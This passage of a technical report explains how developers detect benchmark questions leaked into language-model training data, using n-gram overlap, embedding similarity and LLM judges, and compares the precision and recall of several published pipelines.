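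A judge that receives only the queries flagged by a string rule can reverse false removals, but it can't catch contaminated queries that the rule missed. In the farmer example, the judge could determine that 300 apples give a different answer from 240, but it would never receive the query with "the apples" if the rule didn't flag it.

### How ZebraLogic stayed in Olmo 3's data

Any of the text-matching rules above should detect a long verbatim copy, yet copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles stayed in the roughly 169,000 queries in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct model. Spiesberger and colleagues found them while looking for less obvious matches. They checked only the ten most similar training items for each puzzle, so the true share may be higher. At least 70% of the puzzles with a grid of 4×4 or larger had copies in the data.

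Spiesberger and colleagues do not explain how the puzzles got into the data. A weak matching rule is an unlikely cause, because the copies were exact. More likely, nobody compared this part of the data with ZebraLogic, or someone did but did not remove the matches. The *Olmo 3* report offers some support for this. Olmo 3's developers concentrated their decontamination on midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and on the long-context training that drew on the same data. They cite research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Reinforcement learning comes even later, so the same research would also have been a reason to screen the reinforcement-learning queries carefully.

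The preceding training stage gives another reason to doubt how much the leak raised the model's ZebraLogic score. In that stage, the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and its score rose from 18% to 28.4%, even though Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles in that stage's data. Some of the smaller gain during reinforcement learning may therefore also be genuine.

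In a similar case, the developers did identify the cause. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports that 175 of the 450 items in a logic test (38.9%) shared a 13-word run with the training data, while the mathematics and common-sense tests had no matches. The training and test items for logic came from the same pool of problems. The developers' script checked the other sources for contamination but skipped this pool because they assumed it was only for evaluation. Some of the matches may be between different problems, since logic problems often reuse stock sentences. But removing the flagged items changed individual models' scores by between 0.7 and 22.2 percentage points, so the leak also distorted the comparison between models.

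## Screening with embeddings and a language-model judge

A language model can often recognise a reworded or translated test question, even when it shares no eight-word sequence with the original. Many developers therefore leave the final decision to an LLM judge, a language model that compares one training query with one test question and decides whether the query reveals the test question.

Xin's audit has about 3.3 billion pairs, and a judge that handled 100 pairs a second would need more than a year to check them all. The pipeline that Xin reuses therefore starts with a search that takes little compute and leaves 21,796 candidate pairs, or about one in 150,000. At the same speed, a judge would check those in under four minutes.

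Developers set the search to return too many pairs rather than too few, because the judge can reject a harmless pair but can't catch a leak that the search missed. Xin's pipeline accepts any pair with an 8-gram coverage of at least 0.30. This threshold catches the farmer query with "the apples", which has a coverage of 0.38.

### Searching by embedding

String overlap can propose candidates, but it finds few paraphrases and almost no translations. The search therefore also uses embeddings, as ATLAS does. An embedding model produces one list of numbers for each text, and the program compares two lists *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity:

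$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of the two lists, so that only their direction matters. For example, (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2) have a similarity of 8/9, or about 0.89, while (2, 1, 2) and (2, −2, −1) have a similarity of 0.

This search takes little compute because the embedding model processes each text only once. Xin's audit needs about 1.68 million runs of a small model instead of 3.3 billion runs of a large one. The program still compares every pair of lists, but this is simple arithmetic that graphics processors do in bulk. Spiesberger and colleagues used an embedding model with 8 billion parameters to embed about 260 gigabytes of text in roughly two days on eight H100 processors.

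Long texts need extra care. Xin's pipeline gives the embedding model at most 256 tokens of each text. Most contest problems fit, but the end of a longer query has no effect on its score. The pipeline in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia's report on two open models, instead cuts both texts into overlapping windows of 512 bytes, each starting 256 bytes after the one before. An English letter takes one byte. If *q*ᵢ are the windows of the training query and *b*ⱼ those of the test question, the similarity of the two texts is

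$$s(q,b)=\max_{i,j}\,\cos\big(e(q_i),e(b_j)\big),$$

where *e* stands for the embedding. A query of 3,000 bytes has 11 windows and a test question of 900 bytes has three, so the program compares 33 pairs of windows and keeps the highest value. An average would hide a leak that takes up only a small part of a long query.

The windows overlap enough that any passage of up to 257 bytes fits entirely inside at least one. But a short question still shares its window with other text. The farmer question fills less than a fifth of its window, and if the rest is unrelated instructions, the embedding mostly reflects those instructions. An n-gram search does not have this problem, which is one reason to run both.

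### How similarity relates to duplication

Two questions can be similar without one revealing the answer to the other. Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often highly similar texts are duplicates. They used Olmo 3's training data and programming problems from two benchmarks: MBPP, which has short Python tasks for beginners, and CodeForces, which has contest problems. For each problem and each of five training datasets, they sampled 100 texts from the 0.1% most similar to the problem. A judge then decided which texts were semantic duplicates of the problem.

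Among 128,408 pairs of programming tasks, fewer than 1% of those with a similarity below about 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7 and reached 60–85% above 0.8. That last range is wide partly because few pairs scored that high.

No threshold on this curve separates duplicates from the rest. A filter that removed everything above 0.8 would still remove many harmless items and miss the duplicates at 0.5 or 0.6. There could be many of these, because far more pairs have middling similarity than very high similarity. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical threshold between 0.5 and 0.6, which is reasonable for choosing which pairs to send to a judge but much less reasonable for removing items without one.

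A developer also cannot assume that the curve holds for another project, because each embedding model has its own scale. A score of 0.8 from the 8-billion-parameter model in this study may not mean the same as 0.8 from the much smaller Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which Nvidia and Xin's pipeline use. In Xin's mathematics data, most of the sampled items that a 0.80 threshold would remove were different problems.

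The subject also matters, even with the same model. About 40% of the MBPP matches in the top 0.1% were duplicates. For MuSR, a benchmark of long murder mysteries, the highest similarity in the whole search was only about 0.4, and a manual check found no duplicates. Apart from exact copies, the closest matches to ZebraLogic's logic puzzles were mostly much easier puzzles of the same type. Questions with the same format and vocabulary get high similarity scores, whether or not the answer to one helps with the other.

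*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* reports the same difficulty within a single benchmark, MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. A threshold of 0.8 may suit its abstract algebra questions, which resemble one another closely, but would miss reworded sociology questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

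### The LLM decontaminator

The same paper introduced the two-stage method in 2023 under the name LLM decontaminator. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) presents it as a way around the problem of choosing a similarity threshold. The algorithm is short:

1. For each test question, find the *k* training items with the highest embedding similarity.
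2. Put the test question and one of these items into a fixed prompt and ask a strong language model, such as GPT-4, whether they are the same. It returns True or False.
3. Record every pair that gets True.

The search ranks the training items instead of applying a threshold, so it works the same way for different subjects, such as algebra and sociology. The number of judge calls is *k* times the number of test questions, regardless of the size of the training set, so it is known in advance.

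Yang and colleagues developed the method after showing how much reworded questions could distort a score. They had a language model rephrase test questions, then fine-tuned models on the rephrased versions. The open model Llama 2 13B rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Its MMLU score was level with GPT-4's, and a search for shared runs of ten words found none of the rephrased questions. Because this was supervised fine-tuning, the models were also trained on the answers, unlike models in RLVR.

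They then tested several detectors on three MMLU subjects. Each test had 200 pairs, half of them a question with its rephrased version and half random. Each cell in the table shows the range of F1 scores across the three subjects. F1 combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Reworded in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of ten words | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, mainly English model | 0.81–0.99 | 0–0.18 |
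| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.11–0.99 | 0.94–1 |
| LLM decontaminator | 0.94–0.97 | 0.95–0.99 |

Whether a search can find translations evidently depends on the embedding model. The multilingual model found nearly all of them but missed most of the reworded English questions on US history.

Two features of the test favour the judge. The rephrasing procedure tried again whenever a rephrased question still shared too much text with the original, which partly explains the zeros for ten-word runs. The test also used random pairs, which are easy to reject. It included none of the hard cases in mathematics, which are problems with the same template but different numbers.

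The method also found leaks in real datasets. MATHInstruct, a fine-tuning set, contained rephrased versions of 769 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, and MATH's own training portion contained 79. For example, one test problem is to find how many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11, and a training problem is to find how many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11. A model trained only on that portion would still have been trained on a rephrased version of the test problem.

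### Two-stage screening of question sets

In *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a dataset for RLVR. They started with 2.87 million questions, mostly from Math StackExchange. They reversed the direction of the search, using a multilingual embedding model to retrieve the five most similar questions from 14 groups of benchmarks for each training question. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, then compared the training question with each of the five. If it found any of them to be identical or a paraphrase, they removed the training question.

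Their search of the pool before cleaning found matches for 90% of the questions in AIME 2024 and AMC23, 76.6% of MATH-500 and 33.6% of OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems. These rates are probably too high, judging by the two examples that He and colleagues print as contamination. In the first, the training question is about the number of routes across a 20×20 grid. The matching AIME problem is about paths across an 8×8 grid that change direction exactly four times, which takes a different calculation. In the second, the training question is to find the largest amount that coins of 3, 5 and 9 paise cannot pay exactly, which is 7. The matching AMC problem uses coins of 6, 10 and 15 cents and requires the digit sum of the result, which is 11.

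Neither pair is a paraphrase, so the judge did not apply the intended standard. Such errors don't make the final dataset less clean, because they only remove extra questions, but they exaggerate how much of the benchmark appeared in the training data.

*MegaScience* (2025), a dataset of science questions from textbooks, used the same method. It retrieved the five nearest test questions for each of its questions, had the same Llama model judge each pair, and removed the question if any pair was a paraphrase. But its embedding model was built for English, so translated test questions are less likely to reach the judge.

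The reversed search, which starts from the training questions, is better suited to cleaning because it checks every one of them. A search for the *k* training items nearest to each test question misses some copies when a question has more than *k*. However, the number of judge calls in the reversed search grows with the dataset. For He and colleagues, five comparisons for each of 2.87 million questions meant as many as 14 million calls.

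### The Nemotron 3.5 pipeline

Nvidia's pipeline for its Nemotron 3.5 models, from October 2026, is the most fully documented version of the two-stage design.

1. *Normalisation.* From each sample, the program takes only the user's message or the reinforcement-learning query. It deletes stock text that recurs across the sample's dataset, such as instructions on how to format the answer.
2. *Candidate retrieval.* The program compares the sample with every benchmark question in two ways. Verbatim overlap is n-gram coverage, with runs of 8 and 13 words. Semantic overlap is the highest cosine similarity over all pairs of windows. For each benchmark question, the program keeps the 20 samples with the highest combined score and adds the top two on each measure alone. The extra places help a translation, which may have no verbatim overlap at all.
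3. *Verification.* A candidate goes to the judge if its semantic overlap is at least 0.75 or its verbatim overlap is at least 0.5. The judge is Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, with its sampling temperature set to 0 to keep random variation out of its verdicts.
4. *Removal.* The program deletes the sample if any of its pairs receives a contaminating label and a severity of 3 or 4.

The judge is prompted to assess whether training on the sample would give an unfair advantage on the benchmark question. It writes one sentence of reasoning, then chooses one of six labels. The table illustrates the labels with invented training queries, each compared with the farmer question, in which 240 apples go into crates of 15.

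| Label | Meaning | Training query that might receive it | Contaminating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | The same text with at most minor edits | The farmer question with "the apples" for "her apples" | Yes |
| Paraphrase | The same problem in other words | "A grower has 240 apples and boxes that hold 15 each. How many boxes does she fill?" | Yes |
| Answer leakage | Solving the query also produces the benchmark's answer | "Crates hold 15 apples and cost 3 euros. What does a farmer pay to pack 240 apples?" | Yes |
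| Method leakage | The same method with other numbers or surface details | The farmer question with 300 apples | Yes |
| Style overlap | The same topic or format only | "A farmer sells 240 apples at 2 euros each. How much does she earn?" | No |
| No contamination | Unrelated | "Find the sum of all prime numbers below 20." | No |

The judge also gives two scores from 0 to 4. Severity is how important it is to remove the sample, from harmless to essential. Confidence is how sure the judge is of the severity, and the removal rule does not use it. Severity is separate from the label, so a query labeled as method leakage can stay in the data if its severity is 2.

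Training samples often contain instructions, code or markup, which a judge might mistake for part of its own prompt. The pipeline therefore passes both texts as marked strings in JSON. It also shortens each text to at most 8,000 characters by removing the middle, so the judge could miss a benchmark task in the middle of a very long prompt even if the search gave it a high similarity score.

### One pair from start to finish

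Suppose a benchmark has this question: "A bag holds 5 red marbles and 7 blue marbles. You draw two of them at random without replacement. What is the probability that both are red?" The answer is 5/12 × 4/11 = 5/33.

The reinforcement-learning data includes a French query: "Un sac contient 5 billes rouges et 7 billes bleues. On en tire deux au hasard, sans remise. La probabilité que les deux soient rouges s'écrit m/n sous forme irréductible. Calculer m + n." The reference answer is 38, the sum of the reduced fraction's numerator and denominator. The problem is followed by an instruction to reason step by step and put the result in a box.

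Normalisation deletes that line because it appears throughout the dataset. The English question has 27 words, which gives 20 runs of eight words and 15 runs of 13. None of these runs occurs in the French text, so the verbatim overlap is 0 and every string filter in the previous section would keep the query. Each text fits in one window, so there is only one cosine similarity to calculate. If it is 0.83 and few other samples score higher for this question, the query becomes a candidate, and its semantic overlap passes the 0.75 gate.

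The judge then reads both texts. To find *m* + *n*, a model must first work out that the probability is 5/33, which is the benchmark's answer. The label "answer leakage" fits, plausibly with a severity of 4. The program removes the query.

If the embedding model handled French less well and gave the pair a similarity of 0.72, the pair would fail the gate, and the query would stay in the data without being judged. If the French bag held 6 red marbles instead of 5, the similarity would hardly change, but the probability would be 5/26. The label would then probably be method leakage, and whether the query was removed would depend on whether the judge chose a severity of 2 or 3. It is also disputed whether developers should remove such queries.

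### What the pipeline found

The 20,671 samples that Nvidia removed matched questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, accounted for 1,254 of the 1,808 matched questions. A quarter of the problems in MATH-500 had matches, which was among the highest shares of any benchmark. IFBench, which tests instruction-following, and KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, each had matches for about 15% of their items. The eight benchmarks without matches were mostly recent sets of agent tasks and expert-level questions.

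Nvidia's figure of a quarter of MATH-500 is far below the 76.6% that He and colleagues found, but Nvidia's data was not necessarily cleaner. The two datasets came from different sources, and the two judges applied different standards. Nvidia's figure may also include problems that share only a method with a training sample.

The report describes several types of leak that string matching would have missed or that a reviewer might not expect:

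- Some MATH-500 problems appeared in Chinese. A few also asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator.
- Prompts from a chat benchmark turned up in collections for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in languages from Polish to Japanese. One was a well-known puzzle about a short trip, with 50 metres changed to 500 or the reverse.
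- Task descriptions from Terminal-Bench appeared almost word for word inside reinforcement-learning prompts for agents. Setup instructions came first, and the file paths were different.
- Questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, were in the mathematics data. Some were copies, while others appeared as a step in the solution of a larger problem.

The Terminal-Bench cases show why the pipeline measures coverage and compares windows. A similarity score for the whole prompt would have reflected pages of setup text as well as the benchmark task.

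However, Nvidia's list of 30 benchmarks omits some that the report uses to evaluate Nemotron 3.5 Super. The list does not include LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark on which the report gives the model a score of 88.2%, or Apex-Shortlist, a set of contest mathematics problems on which it gives a score of 88.4%. The list also omits every year of the AIME.

### Leaks that never reach the judge

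Nvidia acknowledges that its pipeline always keeps a contaminated sample if the search doesn't select it. Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest how much search depth can matter. They found semantic duplicates for 28% of CodeForces problems when they checked only the nearest training text, and for about 76% when they checked the top 100 from each training dataset. They expect that a deeper search would find more. For the simpler MBPP tasks, the nearest text alone was enough in 90% of cases.

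The cap on candidates can also leave copies of a question in the data after the pipeline has identified it as leaked. Nvidia removed an average of about 11 samples per matched benchmark question, and popular questions probably had many more. If the limit of 24 candidates applies to the whole collection, at least 36 copies of a question with 60 copies would remain. A developer could repeat the search on the cleaned data, where the remaining copies would rank at the top, until the judge flags nothing new.

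This hardly matters when measuring how many test questions have leaked, because one copy is enough to count a question, so Yang and colleagues used *k* = 1 in some of their audits. It does matter when cleaning the training data, because the filter should remove every copy.

Screening only the problem statement can also miss benchmark questions in the response. In fine-tuning data, a user might ask for ten practice problems, and the reply might include a benchmark question. Nvidia's pipeline scores only the user's request, which is harmless. This gap is less serious in RLVR data, because the leaked question is normally in the query.

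RLVR data also includes reference answers, which can be compared along with the problem statements. Xin's pipeline did not send every candidate to the judge. It flagged an unjudged pair if the cosine similarity was at least 0.95 and the final answers matched. Comparing answers takes almost no compute and can separate 240 apples from 300. But it would miss the French marble query, whose answer is 38 rather than 5/33, and small whole numbers often match by chance. Answers are therefore more useful as supporting evidence than as a separate test.

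### The prompt as the definition of contamination

A string filter's standard is its threshold. With a judge, the standard is the wording of the prompt, and the prompts differ considerably.

| Work | Pairs for the judge | Judge | Question for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The *k* nearest training items to each test question | GPT-4 | Are the two the same? |
| He and colleagues | The 5 nearest test questions to each training question | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Are they identical or paraphrases? |
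| *MegaScience* | The 5 nearest test questions to each training question | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Are they paraphrases? |
| Spiesberger and colleagues | 100 training texts per test problem and dataset | Gemini 3 Flash, then Gemini 3 Pro | Does the training task match or include the test task, or supply its key insight? |
| Xin's pipeline | Some of the pairs above a text or embedding threshold | A language model | Is the query the same, a larger problem containing the test question, a variant, or different? |
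| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | Up to 24 samples per test question, if they pass the gate | Claude Opus 4.6 | Would the sample give an unfair advantage, and how severe is it? |

The farmer query with 300 apples is not a paraphrase, so a judge following He and colleagues' instruction would keep it. Xin's pipeline would label it a variant and also keep it, but a judge using Nvidia's prompt would label it as contamination. All three could therefore report different amounts of contamination from the same search on the same data, even if no judge made an error.

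The wording of the judge's question can vary even within one study. For MBPP, Spiesberger and colleagues asked their first judge whether two texts describe the same programming task. For CodeForces, they asked whether seeing the training problem could help with the test problem, and listed a shared key insight as a relevant connection. The broader question suits contest problems, because solving them often depends mostly on finding the insight, but the duplicate rates for the two benchmarks therefore measure slightly different things.

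Detailed labels make such differences easier to handle than a plain True or False. A developer who stores the labels can later decide to keep all changed-number variants and update the list of examples to remove without calling the judge again. Anyone who reuses the dataset could do the same if the labels came with it.

### The cost of judging

Nvidia reports that the judge found severe contamination in about 3% of the pairs it checked. Each of the 20,671 removed samples had at least one such pair, so the judge must have checked roughly 700,000 pairs or more. That is a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, which number around 700 billion when calculated from the reported percentages. Checking them still takes a large number of calls to a leading commercial model, and each new benchmark requires more.

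Screening with a cheaper judge first can save money. Spiesberger and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, a fast model, read all the sampled pairs and sent only the ones it flagged to the stronger Gemini 3 Pro. The second reading can overturn false alarms, but it can't recover duplicates that the first judge rejected.

Spiesberger and colleagues also trained small open models to reproduce the judge's labels, using about 13,000 labelled pairs for each benchmark. The classifiers agreed with the judge on 96.8% of held-out pairs for MBPP and 95.3% for CodeForces. The team recommends that researchers release such a classifier for general use in place of similarity thresholds. This would make it practical to check far more candidates per question. The classifier would also apply the judge's standard for what counts as a duplicate. Both classifiers were trained on programming tasks, so a developer of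 mathematics data would need new labels.

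## How many false removals and misses each method produces

Developers who screen their data usually report how many items they removed, but that number doesn't measure how many removals were correct or how many leaks remain. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on open multilingual models, says that a filter removed 60,367 of the 346,751 samples (17.4%) in one multilingual fine-tuning set. The developers attribute most of these removals to false positives, which they call common in multilingual data. Another multilingual set in the same collection lost only 47 of 219,223 samples. Without the developers' explanation, a reader could mistake the first set's high removal rate for heavy contamination.

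A filter's count of contaminated documents can be too high or too low. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a study of synthetic textbooks as training data, flags any document that shares 13 consecutive words with a test question. It describes the resulting counts as upper bounds because partial overlaps are often harmless, but it acknowledges that the filter does not rule out paraphrases. *K2-Horizon* calls contamination rare because its filter flagged at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of its data, but that filter cannot find paraphrases either.

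To measure false removals and misses, researchers need items they already know to be contaminated or clean. Xin had people review pairs from real RLVR data, Nvidia altered test questions, and Spiesberger and colleagues used semantic duplicates of programming tasks.

### Xin's reviewed pairs

Xin grouped the 21,796 candidate pairs by dataset, benchmark, similarity score and the rules that flagged them, then drew up to two pairs from each group. In the results, each sampled pair represents an equal share of its group, so if Xin drew two pairs from a group of 40, each counts as 20. This keeps large groups from being underrepresented, but a single reviewer decision can noticeably change a result.

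Xin split the sample of 594 pairs into 448 for choosing a similarity threshold (the calibration set) and 146 for testing it (the held-out set). The held-out pairs come from three datasets, including Big-Math, and their test questions do not appear in the calibration set.

Two reviewers labelled every pair without seeing the scores, the dataset or each other's labels. They labelled a pair contaminated if the two problems were the same, even in different words, or if the training query revealed solution information specific to the test question. They labelled variants with changed numbers, related problems and unrelated problems harmless. They could also answer "uncertain". The reviewers agreed on 531 pairs (89.4%), and a third review settled the other 63.

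Xin compared eight removal rules:

- The exact rule removes only exact and near-exact copies.
- The text rule also removes queries with a 13-gram coverage of at least 0.5 or an estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7.
- Five similarity rules remove everything the text rule removes, plus any query with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 or 0.98.
- The judge rule relies mainly on an LLM judge's labels, with fixed text and similarity rules for pairs the judge has not read.

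### Results on the held-out pairs

| Rule | Leaks flagged | Harmless pairs flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 30 | 0 | 100% | 7% |
| Text | 128 | 55.5 | 70% | 30% |
| Similarity 0.98 | 128 | 55.5 | 70% | 30% |
| Similarity 0.95 | 267 | 60.5 | 82% | 63% |
| Similarity 0.90 | 374 | 187.5 | 67% | 88% |
| Similarity 0.85 | 413 | 1,057.5 | 28% | 97% |
| Similarity 0.80 | 422 | 2,222.5 | 16% | 99% |
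| Judge | 419 | 8 | 98% | 98% |

All counts are weighted, and precision leaves out the uncertain pairs. Xin reports every column except the number of leaks flagged, which follows from the others. The text rule, for example, flagged 55.5 harmless pairs with a precision of 69.75%, so harmless pairs made up the remaining 30.25% of what it flagged:

$$\frac{55.5}{0.3025}\approx 183.5,\qquad 183.5-55.5=128.$$

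The text rule caught 128 leaks, which is 30.05% of all the leaks in the held-out set, so the set contains about 426 (128/0.3005). The other rows fit the same total. The text rule therefore missed almost 300 leaks, and the judge rule missed about seven.

None of the similarity rules reached 90% on both precision and recall. A similarity cutoff of 0.80 caught nearly every leak but flagged more than five harmless pairs for each leak it caught. At a cutoff of 0.95, most of the flagged pairs were leaks, but the rule missed more than a third of all leaks.

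### What a lower threshold adds

Precision was lower at the strictest similarity threshold, 0.98, than at 0.95, because every similarity rule includes the text rule and its errors. At 0.98, the embeddings flagged no held-out pairs that the text rule had not already flagged, so the rows for the two rules are identical. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 added about 139 leaks and only five harmless pairs, so the text rule's 55.5 errors made up a smaller share of the flagged pairs.

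Subtracting each row from the next shows what each range of similarity scores adds beyond the text rule. The same calculation works for the calibration set, which has about 235 leaks.

| Cosine similarity | Held-out: leaks added | Held-out: harmless pairs added | Calibration: leaks added | Calibration: harmless pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 or more | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| 0.95 to 0.98 | 139 | 5 | 17 | 63 |
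| 0.90 to 0.95 | 107 | 127 | 65 | 219.5 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 39 | 870 | 59 | 1,231 |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 9 | 1,165 | 19 | 2,568 |

Almost all the pairs added between 0.95 and 0.98 were leaks in the held-out set, but most were harmless in the calibration set. A developer who had seen only the held-out data might have considered 0.95 a safe threshold. These estimates come from small samples, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

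In the table, pairs with a similarity between 0.80 and 0.85 were almost never leaks. Sending the judge only pairs that were flagged by the text rule or had a similarity of at least 0.85 would roughly halve the number it has to check, but would miss 3% of the leaks in the held-out set and 8% in the calibration set. Raising the threshold to 0.90 would increase those figures to 12% and 33%, which is hard to justify when the whole search produced fewer than 22,000 pairs.

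Before anyone labelled a pair, Xin decided to compare the five thresholds on the calibration set and choose the lowest with a precision of at least 90%, counting uncertain pairs as errors. The highest precision was 21%, at a threshold of 0.90, so Xin chose none of them.

### Why the text rule did worse on the calibration set

The text rule's precision was 18% on the calibration set, where it flagged 61 leaks and 285 harmless pairs (weighted counts), and 70% on the held-out set. Its recall was similar on the two sets, at 26% and 30% respectively.

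Two differences between the sets account for nearly all of the drop in precision. Leaks were rarer in the calibration set, which had about 22 harmless pairs for each leak, compared with eight in the held-out set. The text rule also flagged a larger share of the harmless pairs in the calibration set, 5.6% compared with 1.7%. If it had flagged only 1.7% of them, its precision would have been about 41%, so neither difference explains the drop by itself.

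Xin does not explain why the text rule flagged more harmless pairs, but the choice of datasets is a plausible reason. The calibration set includes the training portions of MATH and GSM8K, whose problems come from the same sources as the test questions and often share their templates. The text rule tends to flag problems that share most of their wording with a test question but use different numbers.

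The judge rule was much steadier, with precision of 95% on the calibration set and 98% on the held-out set, and recall of at least 98% on both. If uncertain pairs count as errors, its precision falls to 81% on the calibration set and 94% on the held-out set, so it would also have failed the 90% target on the calibration set. Most of the shortfall comes from pairs that the reviewers could not classify, which have a weight of about 42, compared with 11 for the pairs they considered harmless.

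### False removals among individual queries

A training item can match several test questions, so removing it may be right even if a reviewer finds one match harmless. Xin therefore drew a second sample of 80 training items, five from each dataset, and had the reviewers check every candidate pair for each item. A removal counted as false only if all of the item's pairs were harmless.

The last column of the table covers the full collection of 1,673,514 items rather than the sample.

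| Rule | Sampled items removed | Confirmed false | Undecided | Items removed from the full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Text | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1,021 |
| Similarity 0.98 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1,106 |
| Similarity 0.95 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1,491 |
| Similarity 0.90 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2,720 |
| Similarity 0.85 | 25 | 19 | 1 | 7,701 |
| Similarity 0.80 | 59 | 52 | 2 | 16,067 |
| Judge | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1,314 |

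At a threshold of 0.80, 52 of the 59 removals (88%) were false, five were correct and two were undecided. The judge rule removed only six items, of which five were correct removals, probably the same five, and one was undecided.

The judge rule's lack of confirmed false removals is weak evidence of its precision, because the sample is small. If 45% of its removals were false, five randomly chosen removals would all be correct about one time in twenty. The 594 reviewed pairs are better evidence. The check for second matches made little difference here, since the 80 items had only 83 candidate pairs.

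In the full collection, the judge rule removed 1,314 items, the 0.95 rule removed 1,491, and the 0.80 rule removed 16,067. Although the 0.95 rule removed slightly more items than the judge rule, it found far fewer of the leaks in both sets of reviewed pairs.

Even the 0.80 rule removed less than 1% of the collection, and it hardly changed each dataset's share. A developer with plenty of data may accept that loss in exchange for fewer leaks. The stronger objection to the rule is that reporting 16,067 contaminated items would greatly exaggerate the problem. It is unknown whether the removed queries would have improved a model, because Xin did not train any models.

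### Limits of Xin's recall figures

The 0.80 rule's 99% recall is largely a result of how the search was designed. The semantic search proposes only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.80, so the rule flags all of them and can miss only leaks that only the text search proposed. Like the other recall figures, the 99% excludes leaks that neither search proposed.

The judge rule has another advantage because its labels separate the same problem from a variant, which is also how the reviewers separated contaminated pairs from harmless ones. Overlap and similarity scores cannot make that distinction directly. The judge's high precision therefore shows that it can apply this standard consistently, but a developer who wants to remove variants would need different figures.

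The same two people labelled both samples, and Xin reports their agreement without correcting for chance. All the data is mathematics in English, so the audit does not cover translations.

### Nvidia's altered test questions

For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, Nvidia generated its own leaks, so it knew that every one was a leak. It took all the questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, the benchmark of command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. It altered each question in 13 ways, at four strengths from 0.25 to 0.9. Some alterations add typing errors or stray spaces, others cut or reorder the text, and three use a language model to paraphrase, translate or generalise the problem. The judge was a different model, so it could not recognise the rewrites as its own.

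This produced 4,361 altered Terminal-Bench tasks and 9,702 altered GPQA questions. Nvidia added 731 questions from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repair tasks, and 12,032 from MMLU-Pro as harmless items. These cover the same fields as the two target benchmarks, so they are harder to rule out as contamination than random text.

On Terminal-Bench, verbatim overlap of at least 0.5 recovered 26.3% of the altered tasks, embedding similarity of at least 0.85 recovered 61.2%, and the LLM judge recovered 87.5%. Nvidia had chosen overlap and similarity thresholds at which neither measure flagged any of the 12,763 harmless items, and the judge flagged one of them.

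The next table shows recall for each alteration, averaged over the four strengths. An altered question counts as recovered if at least one of the three methods matched it to its original.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Changed upper and lower case | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Buried among other questions | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Nearby words reordered | 99.7% | 99.4% |
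| Paraphrased | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translated | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Extra spaces | 92.7% | 93.9% |
| Only the beginning kept | 90.2% | 68.8% |
| Wrong characters | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Only the middle kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| Only the end kept | 80.9% | 71.1% |
| Generalised | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

Paraphrases were among the easier cases to detect, although they defeat most string-matching rules. Translations were harder, especially translations of GPQA questions, and nearly all of those detected would have been missed without the judge. Nvidia attributes the lower recall on GPQA to its short questions, which contain less distinctive text than the long Terminal-Bench tasks. Many contest problems are also short, so the GPQA column may better indicate recall on mathematics, although Nvidia did not check either benchmark's results against mathematical questions.

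At the highest strengths, heavy deletion or generalisation often made the original question unrecognisable. Nvidia still counted these texts as leaks, so recall for recognisable leaks was probably higher than the table shows.

In other respects, the test was easier than real screening. The table combines three methods, but the working pipeline removes a sample only if the judge labels it contaminated, so the 87.5% for the judge alone is the fairer figure. The difference is small, since the Terminal-Bench column averages about 89% when weighted by the number of questions.

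The test also cannot have applied the pipeline's usual limit of 24 candidates per question to all the altered versions at once. The totals correspond to 49 altered versions of each question (a verbatim copy has only one strength), so the limit would have kept recall at or below 49%. Nvidia must have lifted the limit or tested the alterations separately. The results therefore do not cover leaks that the pipeline misses because other candidates fill the list.

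Nvidia's judge produced one false positive in 12,763 test comparisons, but its error rate on real data is probably higher. The search had selected the real pairs for their similarity, whereas the harmless items in the test were questions from another benchmark in the same field. At the test's rate, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 55 of the roughly 700,000 real pairs it checked, a negligible number beside the 20,671 samples removed. Nobody has reported a human review of the removed samples.

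### Published filters on semantic duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues used their own search and judges to find semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data, then applied other developers' published filters to those duplicates. All the duplicates match programming tasks from CodeForces or MBPP.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character rule | 6.52% | 0.27% |
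| GPT-3's 13-gram rule | 6.09% | 0.10% |
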